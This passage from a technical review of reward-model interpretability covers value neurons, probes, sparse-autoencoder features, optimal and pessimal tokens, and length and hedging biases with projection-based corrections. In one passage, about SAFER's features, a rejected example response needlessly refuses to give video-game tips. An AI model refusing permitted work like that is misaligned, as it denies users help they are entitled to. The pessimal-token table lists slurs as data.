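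### Sparse value neurons in ordinary language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report the earliest layers in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, using its hidden state before it had written any of the answer. Each probe was a small two-layer network rather than a single direction. When they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, the probes stayed roughly as accurate using under 1% of the hidden state's entries, which they call *value neurons*. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found these neurons as early as layers 2 to 4.

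To test whether the model uses these entries, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the hidden state to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally solved 75.2% of problems on a maths test. The table gives the percentage it solved afterwards. Wanda is a published method for finding important weights.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random entries | Entries chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
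| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

Zeroing entries picked by a probe for next-token prediction had no effect either. In layer 2, zeroing the value neurons also cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward, but they call the evidence preliminary. The selected entries may overlap with those with unusually large values, and the selection may vary between probes.

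Their interventions face the same objection as Nadaf's early swaps. Damage in layer 5 can ruin a maths solution even if that layer contains no estimate of success. Errors also have more chances to build up in a long solution than in a one-word fact, which could explain some of the difference between the tests.

Xu and colleagues found value neurons in layers 2 to 4, which is consistent with the verdict forming at a depth of 0.90 in Skywork's model. Their probes predict whether a model will succeed at a problem, while a reward model scores a finished response. They also trained a new probe for each layer, so they could find information that a fixed reward direction would miss.

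### Three meanings of "where"

A claim about where a reward model computes its verdict can mean three things:

- **Where the verdict becomes readable:** the first layer at which a probe trained for that layer can predict which response will win.
- **Where it is written:** the sublayers that add most of the gap along the reward direction. Attribution and the reward lens measure this.
- **What it depends on:** the sublayers whose output changes the verdict when a researcher replaces it. Patching measures this, if the replacement is a realistic one.

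In the earlier example, the verdict becomes readable at layer 10, and layer 30 writes it. The verdict depends on both layers and on every earlier sublayer that helped encode the text.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested where a preference becomes readable and what the resulting choice depends on. They studied Gemma-3-27B, an ordinary language model with 62 layers, as it chose which of two tasks to carry out. They used its choices to estimate how much it preferred each of 6,000 tasks, then trained probes to predict these estimates from the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn.

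Predictions of the preference at layer 2 already had a correlation of about 0.6 with the true values, and predictions were most accurate between layers 26 and 35. The directions that worked in early layers were nearly at right angles to those that worked in late ones, so a lens that used a late direction at every layer would have missed the early signal.

Interventions affected the model's choice only at certain depths. Adding the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's changed the choice mainly in layers 17 to 26. At layer 23, it moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Gilg and colleagues also replaced the hidden state at the closing marker with the one from a prompt that listed the tasks in reverse order. This flipped more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, but almost none before layer 25 or from layer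 35 on, even though the preference was still readable there.

However, when Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from every token, 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same. The model could apparently use other directions, although removing one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better, but steering along its direction had almost no effect in a pilot with ten pairs.

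A researcher could do the same kind of swap in a reward model by replacing the readout token's whole hidden state after a given layer with the one from the other response. Swapping only this token avoids the problem of unequal lengths. After the last layer, the swap must reproduce the other response's score exactly. If it already did so after layer 20, the readout token would be getting no further information from the text that affects the verdict, even if most of the gap along *w* appeared only at layer 29.

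## Which features turn up when researchers look without a suspect in mind?

Benchmarks such as RM-Bench measure faults that researchers already suspect, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Researchers with no fault in mind can score a huge number of texts and look at those with the highest and lowest scores. They can also split hidden states into parts and measure how much each part adds to the score.

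### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Skywork's Llama model and ArmoRM. It had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma 2 vocabulary about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

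They call the highest-scoring tokens *optimal* and the lowest-scoring ones *pessimal*. The table compares two small models from the same developer.

| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal tokens | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20) |
| Pessimal tokens | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs (about −9.5) | ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3), "jihadists" (−11.1) |

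"Sonder", coined in 2012, means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Most of the second model's lowest-scoring tokens are code fragments like ".assertFalse".

The ten models' token rankings correlated positively but varied a lot. Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked tokens more similarly. Sharing a base model added a little to the similarity, with a regression coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. This is weak evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. The controlled comparison in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides much stronger evidence.

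#### Positive and negative words

Christian and colleagues then compared the scores with a standard list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher, as they should for this prompt. In eight of the ten models, the score also rose more per rating point among positive words than among negative ones.

Asking for the "best" thing gave the same pattern in nine models. Asking for the "worst" thing reversed it on average, but only five models did so individually. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which response is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful responses. They didn't test this by training reward models on answers to both questions. When annotators compare two responses, both questions give the same label unless the wording changes people's choices.

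Many tokens scored low on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few scored high on both, including "sonder" and non-committal answers such as "depends". The score therefore partly reflects whether a token is a plausible answer at all.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "best" prompt, this effect was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. Most of the effect seems to arise because positive words tend to be more common. For the "worst" prompt, it remained significant in eight models after the same correction, so word frequency probably has some influence of its own.

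#### Comparison with human rankings

As an outside check, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. The data cover about 7,500 items and 1.8 million comparisons. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. If there are no ties, a model on average orders about 65% of item pairs the way people do, and two models agree on about 78%.

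Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The largest gaps included "Human sexual activity" (45th for visitors, 5,913th for the models) and "Black people" (about 203rd and 6,591st). Christian and colleagues attribute the low scores for identity terms to safety training, where these words may appear disproportionately in rejected responses. This is hard to confirm because the developers document their training data poorly.

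A low score for an ethnic group doesn't necessarily show bias against that group, because naming any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever is a strange answer. Comparing the scores of different groups would be a better test. The website's visitors also weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question.

#### What one-token answers miss

Scoring every two-token response would take billions of runs, so Christian and colleagues searched longer responses with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. In the Gemma-based model above, "LOVE" scored 4.56 on its own but 9.05 between the double asterisks that mark bold text. The lowest score found was −9.6 for a single token and −17.0 for a longer response, a string of code fragments, so one-token responses cover only part of the range of scores.

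"Jews" appeared in low-scoring responses to both the "greatest" and "worst" prompts. Either score is defensible on its own, but together they suggest that the model penalises the word regardless of the question. Christian and colleagues didn't formally test the framing effects or the match with human rankings on longer responses. Because reward models learn mostly from full-length answers, their scores for single words may be weak evidence of how they judge ordinary text.

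### How much does a dictionary feature add to the score?

Suppose a sparse autoencoder splits the final hidden state into a fixed offset *c*, active features with directions *d*_i and activities *z*_i, and a reconstruction error *e*. The score is then

*r* = *b* + *w* · *c* + Σ *z*_i (*w* · *d*_i) + *w* · *e*

A feature's weight is *w* · *d*_i, and it contributes that weight times its activity. The table works through an invented response.

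| Part of the hidden state | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for polite refusals | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature for insults | 2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Offset and constant | – | – | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.3 |
| Score | | | 0.6 |

Half of this score comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Autoencoder training penalises errors equally in every direction, but only the part of the error along *w* affects the score. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states well overall and still miss much of the difference between two scores.

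The formula doesn't work at earlier layers, because later layers process the features further. Researchers instead remove a feature by subtracting *z*_i*d*_i from the hidden state, run the remaining layers and measure how much the score changes.

An early study used this method in 2024 on a reward model with about seven billion parameters. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on each of six layers. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps from Anthropic's preference data and used gradients to estimate every feature's effect. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time.

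Some features had large effects. Removing one that responded to "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, or raised it for "Thank you. No problem!" and for conceding that the user was right. The researchers then wrote new texts to test these findings, and adding the thank-you phrase to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

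Removing the features usually undid only part of the change in score, so other features or the reconstruction error must account for the rest. The penalty on web addresses probably comes from the training data, where "https://" appears only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199.

### Finding safety features through the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety in reward models with one and three billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features and reads the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature they compute

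*s*_i = (*h*_i⁺ − *h*_i⁻) / (*h*_i⁺ + *h*_i⁻ + *C*)

where *h*_i⁺ and *h*_i⁻ are the feature's total activity on chosen and rejected responses, and *C* is the average total activity of a feature. With totals of 30 and 10 and *C* = 20, the result is 20 / 60 = 0.33. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how strongly the features with the largest positive or negative values related to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating.

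They tested these features by altering the training data. For each response, they added up the activity of the safe features, subtracted the activity of the unsafe ones, and divided by the response's length. They then subtracted the rejected response's value from the chosen response's value to get a difference for each pair. They flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest differences, or deleted the pairs with the lowest, and trained new reward models. The table shows percent accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

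| Change to the training data | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% flipped, chosen by features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% flipped, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5% flipped, chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 4% deleted, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
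| 4% deleted at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen pairs lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points and left its chat accuracy almost unchanged. Choosing pairs by the reward model's own score gap lowered chat accuracy as well. Choosing them by GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly affected safety accuracy, which stayed at 91.9% with 5% of pairs flipped.

The gains from deleting pairs are less convincing because they are under two points, and randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels also raised the smaller model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points, which can only be chance.

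The flipping results show that the features can identify pairs with a strong safety signal, but not that the reward model uses them to compute its score. Any good detector of refusals and harmful content might pick out similar pairs. Shi and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale. They took one feature, which responds to refusals and discouragement of harm, and multiplied its activity by five while the model scored responses. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 across 20 safety pairs and 0.02 across 20 chat pairs. In the one pair for which they report both scores, the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's score didn't change. This is good evidence that one feature affects the score, but they didn't repeat the test for the other 31 features.

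### Building the score out of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid reconstruction error by changing the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, trains an autoencoder on hidden states halfway through a language model, discards the later layers and attaches a score head directly to the feature activities:

*r* = Σ *z*_i *w*_i

In the version built from the first half of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoder has about 65,500 features and keeps at most 192 active for any text. The score is therefore an exact sum of at most 192 terms. One feature, labelled "harmful advice", has a weight of −0.000877. If its activity were 1,000, it would lower the score by 0.877.

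Zhang and colleagues train the score head and the layers below the autoencoder on preference pairs while keeping the encoder fixed. This training can therefore change which texts a feature responds to. They label the features only afterwards, so the labels describe the finished model, but nothing in the training ensures that each feature represents a single concept.

SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, ahead of Skywork's Llama model at 71.8%. Its score was 68.4% when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the pretrained encoder, so the pretrained features helped. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare SARM with an ordinary score head on the same half of the network, so it's unclear whether using features at all raises or lowers accuracy.

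In a smaller version based on a model with 28 layers, accuracy was 36.2% with the autoencoder at layer 7, 53.6% at layer 10, 62.5% at layer 14 and 62.9% at layer 28. When training adapts the lower layers to an early readout, the first half of the network can score responses about as accurately as the whole network. This supports the possibility that ordinary reward models also compute much of the verdict before it appears along their reward direction.

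SARM's design guarantees that changing a feature's weight changes the score of any response where the feature is active. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of safe responses and left most other scores unchanged. Because the effect on the score is guaranteed, the experiment tests whether the feature is active for the right responses, and it tested only one feature.

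#### Features without retraining the language model

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged. It uses published autoencoders to compare how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected responses, and keeps the 128 features with the largest difference each way. It then computes the dot product of the last token's hidden state with each of the 256 features' directions, and trains a small network to turn the results into a score. The table gives percent accuracy with Gemma 2 9B on three datasets.

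| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activities | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones in accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features have a special role. The relevant information is spread widely enough that many sets of directions capture most of it.

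Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions work better on new kinds of text. They used each reward model to filter a policy's training data, then measured how often the trained policy gave the better response a higher probability. On the safety dataset, the result was 79.9% with SparseRM, 78.7% with the whole hidden state and 78.1% with no reward model. SparseRM also scored higher than the whole-hidden-state version on the other two datasets, by 0.9 and 0.3 points. All of these gaps are small for test sets of about a thousand examples.

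### Labels written by a language model

With tens of thousands of features, researchers rarely read the examples for each one themselves. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe features from texts that activated them. Some of the published descriptions fit poorly. A sentence about making code reusable appears as an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". The examples for "Ethical considerations" include a polite invitation to ask more questions, so that feature may respond partly to the way assistants end their answers.

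Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with human ratings on 500 random features. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. But the top rating covers both unsafe content and refusals, so it identifies a feature as related to safety without distinguishing between the two.

One feature is listed as negative, meaning that it is more active in rejected responses, but GPT-4o described it as emphasising harm avoidance. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in a video game. The feature may respond to needless refusals, which would explain why it is more active in rejected responses. A stricter check of the description would use it to predict which new texts activate the feature, and then change only the described property to see whether the reward score changes.

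### Probing for six qualities

Researchers can start from ratings people have already given instead of naming features after finding them. Huo, Wang and colleagues built MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) to test whether a reward model's final hidden state contains information about harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they keep the reward model fixed and train a linear probe on the last token's hidden state. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per quality, and the hard version has three.

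The best eight-billion-parameter reward model in the main comparison averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. The chat model it was built from, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reached 75.2% and 62.0%, so most of the information was already in the model before reward training.

Some results may also reflect uneven labels. Probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, which would happen if 90.9% of the test examples had the same label and each probe always predicted it.

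Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train the same policy. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. This supports using MRMBench to predict how useful a reward model will be. It doesn't show that the probed information caused the better policies, because training a reward model on more data might improve both measures for separate reasons.

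#### Distance to a cluster

Their second method, *inference-time probing*, aims to show which quality a particular score depends on. For each quality, they group the hidden states of rated responses into clusters and compute the centre of each. For a new response with hidden state *h*, they measure the distance to each centre *c*:

*d* = ‖*h* − *c*‖

The researchers interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres, for example, as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness, and a question about making a pipe bomb landed close to those centres. But the distance formula doesn't include the reward direction, *w*. If *w* = (0, 1), moving *h* from (1, 1) to (5, 1) can change its distance to every centre without changing the score. The distance shows which rated responses a new one resembles, but the score may not depend on the quality they share.

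The method was more useful for choosing which responses to discard during reinforcement learning. When Huo and colleagues discarded those far from every centre, the resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. They report these win rates for only one random seed. A simple explanation is that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar responses, which could be true even if the centres don't explain any individual score.

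### Do ArmoRM's labels match what it measures?

ArmoRM's 19 outputs have names from the start because Wang and colleagues fitted them to labelled ratings. Even an output that fits its ratings well may also measure something other than the quality it is named after.

A 2026 audit tested this by checking how often each output was higher for the better response in a pair. It used 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, and pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset in which human ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on the others. Some of the audit's names for outputs, such as "engagement", don't match ArmoRM's published objectives, so the table gives percentages for only the five outputs that HelpSteer2 also rates.

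| Output | Anthropic pairs | Pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 95.0 |

The low figures for Anthropic's data could occur even if the labels are correct. A perfect measure of verbosity would score below 50% on any dataset where people usually preferred the shorter response. Anthropic's dataset also mixes pairs judged on helpfulness with pairs judged on harmlessness, and in the second group a helpful answer to a dangerous request should lose.

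The second column is a fairer test. The verbosity output clearly measures something close to verbosity, and the complexity output also did well, though on only 35 pairs. The other three were much less accurate. Across 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and correctness outputs had a rank correlation of 0.94, so they carry nearly the same information, and raising the weight of either would have almost the same effect.

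## How does length enter the score, and can it be taken out?

Length is the best-known spurious feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF increased rewards mainly by making answers longer, and that training on a reward based only on length gave most of the same improvement. They traced this to reward models that had learned from their training pairs to favor longer answers.

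Developers have since chosen training data to counter this preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see how much of it remains. The oldest is built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model without a causal mask. The other four are among the strongest recent open reward models. One is from the Allen Institute for AI, and three are from Skywork's second series, which is newer than the Skywork model discussed so far.

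Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B attempt grade-school maths problems 100 times each. For each problem they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, in percent.

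| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it usually scored the correct one higher when the correct one was much longer. The recent models make the opposite error and penalize longer solutions. The Allen Institute's model chose the correct solution 25 points less often when that solution was written verbosely.

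The instructions for the rewritten solutions asked for extra explanation and context, which many readers of a simple sum would also dislike, so the low scores don't establish a penalty on length itself. In the same study, the recent models' scores rise with length across all the responses in RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. But those figures pool different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. Among 64 answers to the same chat prompt, the average correlation for each recent model lies between −0.06 and 0.13, compared with 0.17 for DeBERTa. The recent models therefore have only a weak length preference among ordinary answers to one prompt, and whether they favor longer or shorter answers depends on the model and the texts.

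### Removing a direction from the readout

Fein and colleagues correct the bias with a probe and a projection. They collect the last token's final hidden state for a set of verbose correct solutions and for the concise versions of the same solutions. The probe is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1:

*p* = (mean of verbose states − mean of concise states) / (length of that difference)

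This is a *difference-of-means* probe. *Null-space projection* then removes the part of a hidden state that lies along *p*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

The score head reads *h*′ instead of *h*. If the head is linear, the new score is

*r*′ = *w* · *h* − (*w* · *p*)(*p* · *h*) + *b* = (*w* − (*w* · *p*) *p*) · *h* + *b*

The edit is therefore the same as replacing the reward direction *w* with

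*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *p*) *p*

and leaving the hidden state alone. A developer could make this change to the score head once, and scoring would cost nothing extra. But because every layer computes what it did before, the edit can't show where or how the network measures length. It would look the same whether that happened in layer 2 or layer 30.

The formula makes *w*′ perpendicular to *p*, which guarantees that the verbose and concise solutions used to build the probe now have exactly the same average score. The useful evidence therefore comes from other texts.

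The example texts determine what else the edit removes. To illustrate, we can use a reward direction of (1.5, 0.5) and the two-entry hidden state from the first section, where the first entry rises with accuracy and the second with length.

| Difference between the example groups | *p* | New reward direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Length and accuracy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.72, −0.54) |

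In the first case, the edit removes only the weight on length. In the second, the verbose examples were also more accurate, so the edit halves the weight on accuracy and turns the preference for length into a penalty. Fein and colleagues reduce this risk by using correct solutions in both groups, but the verbose solutions may still differ from the others in thoroughness or clarity.

The derivation may not hold for the DeBERTa model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*. Hugging Face's code for classifiers of this type takes the hidden state of the first token, not the last, and passes it through an extra layer before the final linear map. DeBERTa's own code also applies a non-linear function after that layer. Fein and colleagues describe using the last token's state in all five models, so it's unclear where the edit acts in the DeBERTa model.

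### What the edit changed

The table shows each result before and after the edit. The first column repeats the test with verbose correct solutions. The other two use RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied than the maths problems used for the probe.

| Reward model | Verbose correct solution preferred (%) | Correlation of score with length | RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
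| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4 → 89.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8 → 77.9 |

DeBERTa lost nearly all of its correlation with length, even though the probe came from maths solutions alone. However, the edited model showed little ability to pick out better answers. It preferred correct maths solutions slightly less than half the time in either form, and its RewardBench 2 accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, both before and after the edit.

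Three of the recent models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose solutions, while the change in Skywork's Llama model wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy with concise solutions changed by less than a point in all four. But their correlation with length went up, most clearly in the Allen Institute's model. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as undoing an overcorrection, which fits the maths test. However, counting both this increase and DeBERTa's decrease as successes would require an estimate of how much correlation a fair judge would show, and nobody has that estimate for RewardBench 2.

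Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit does no significant harm, because a statistical test rules out a drop of five points. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

#### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-N selection is a more practical test, because the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt from a small Llama model. They built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts, and tested it on 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

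They then compared the answers selected with and without the edit, using a win rate that adjusts for length. Answers selected with the edit won 54.4% of the time for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models. They won 46.2% of the time for the Allen Institute's model, which had preferred slightly shorter answers before the edit.

On maths problems, the mean accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The edit made the recent models' choices less dependent on length but no more accurate.

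#### Is one direction enough?

Fein and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using the final hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. They measured how well each classifier separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Allen Institute's model, separation fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the linearly readable information about verbosity. In Skywork's smallest model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the hidden state still contains information about verbosity along other directions. That information can still affect the score through the reward direction.

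### Hedging and the order of options

The same edit also greatly reduces the penalty for hedging. Fein and colleagues used questions from four benchmarks to compare plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to the correct answer made the models score it above a plain wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After the edit, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the models.

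The projection removes the average penalty almost by design, so the remaining preference is more informative. Reward models that had ranked the plain answers correctly still preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 55% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, while those that had ranked them wrongly preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Without the general penalty on hedging, the scores better reflect whether the model can answer the question.

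Removing the whole direction isn't always best. In a related test, Fein and colleagues used answers that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence label each reward model preferred and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in its Llama model. Removing half of the component left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. The confidence directions in that model evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

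The effect of answer order was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the projection reduced the standard deviation across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa. In the recent models it fell by at most three points, and in Skywork's Llama model it didn't fall at all. This may be because the recent models' scores hardly depend on the directions the probe found. The projection also couldn't remove the preference for agreement with the user without side effects, and Fein and colleagues expect it to fail on preferences for particular language models' writing styles.

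### Correcting the score instead of the hidden state

The simplest correction ignores the network and adjusts the number it produces. A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount per character, commonly

*r*′ = *r* − 0.001 × (number of characters)

The right length penalty depends on the reward model's scale. Suppose the penalty subtracts one point for every extra 1,000 characters. On RewardBench 2, one point is about a tenth of the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but more than a third of the gap for the Allen Institute's model.

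Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the adjustment from the scores themselves. They take a large set of scored responses and use *local regression* to predict the score from length. For each length, the method fits a straight line in which responses of similar length count most. It then subtracts the prediction:

*r*′ = *r* − (predicted score for a response of this length)

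Suppose responses of about 1,500 characters score 2.0 on average, and those of about 500 characters score 1.2. Subtracting these averages lowers a long response's score from 2.3 to 0.3 and a short one's from 1.7 to 0.5, so the short one now ranks higher. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.293. The penalty reduced it to 0.209 and the regression to 0.023. The penalty did worse partly because it made some models score shorter responses higher. Applying the regression after the penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point.

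Local regression assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer responses really are better, it removes a fair reward along with the bias. It also pools responses to different prompts, which can create a bias where there was none. Here is an invented case:

| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −0.4 |
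| B | 400 | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 500 | 3 | −0.2 |

Length does not affect the reward model's score within each prompt. But prompt B has both longer answers and higher scores, so a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.6 per 100 words. After subtracting that line from the scores, the shorter answer scores higher for both prompts.

Fein and colleagues found this pattern on the AlpacaEval answers, where the regression reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but slightly raised the average size within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12. In Skywork's smallest model, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23. The regression is better suited to comparing language models that answer the same prompts than to choosing among answers to one prompt. Huang and colleagues found that it brought reward models' rankings of language models closer to human votes.

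### Holding neurons at their medians

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that changes values inside the network instead. CIRM targets five surface cues: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt.

They run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and record every neuron's activation at the last token. A neuron here is a single number computed inside an attention or feed-forward sublayer. For each cue, they select the *k* neurons whose activations correlate most positively with it and the *k* whose activations correlate most negatively. They choose *k* for each cue with an automated search on the same examples. When the model scores a new response, they fix the selected neurons at their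 median values over the 500 examples.

If *m** stands for the fixed values, the gap between two responses becomes

gap = *r*(*x*₁, *m**) − *r*(*x*₂, *m**)

Differences in length can no longer affect the gap through the selected neurons, though they can still affect it through others.

Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM to two reward models. In GRM, a two-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, the search selected 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total), including 10,000 for length. In FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3 8B, it selected only 1,900 neurons (0.085%), including 1,000 for length.

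#### What can vary at a token that is always the same?

In both models, the neurons that correlated most strongly with the cues were mainly in early layers, except those for word overlap in FsfairX. Most of the neurons for length were in the *query projections*, which produce the query vectors used in attention.

Chat templates usually end every text with the same marker, so the last token starts from the same vector however long the response is. At that token, the first layer's query projection takes only this vector as input, so it gives the same output for every text and can't contain length neurons.

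Attention in the first layer can change this. If one head gives every token the same raw score, each token in a text of *T* tokens gets a weight of 1/*T*. The start token's weight is then 1% in a text of 100 tokens and 0.2% in a text of 500. Its value vector is the same for every text, so the size of its contribution to the head's output indicates the length, and the second layer's queries can already reflect it. Both base models also make attention depend on the distance between tokens, which provides more information about the last token's position.

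A layer computes its queries before its attention collects any information, so a last-token query that varies with length reflects what earlier layers brought in. Shinoda and colleagues instead explain the query neurons by noting that the last token's queries can attend to the whole text, but that attention can't affect the queries used to compute it.

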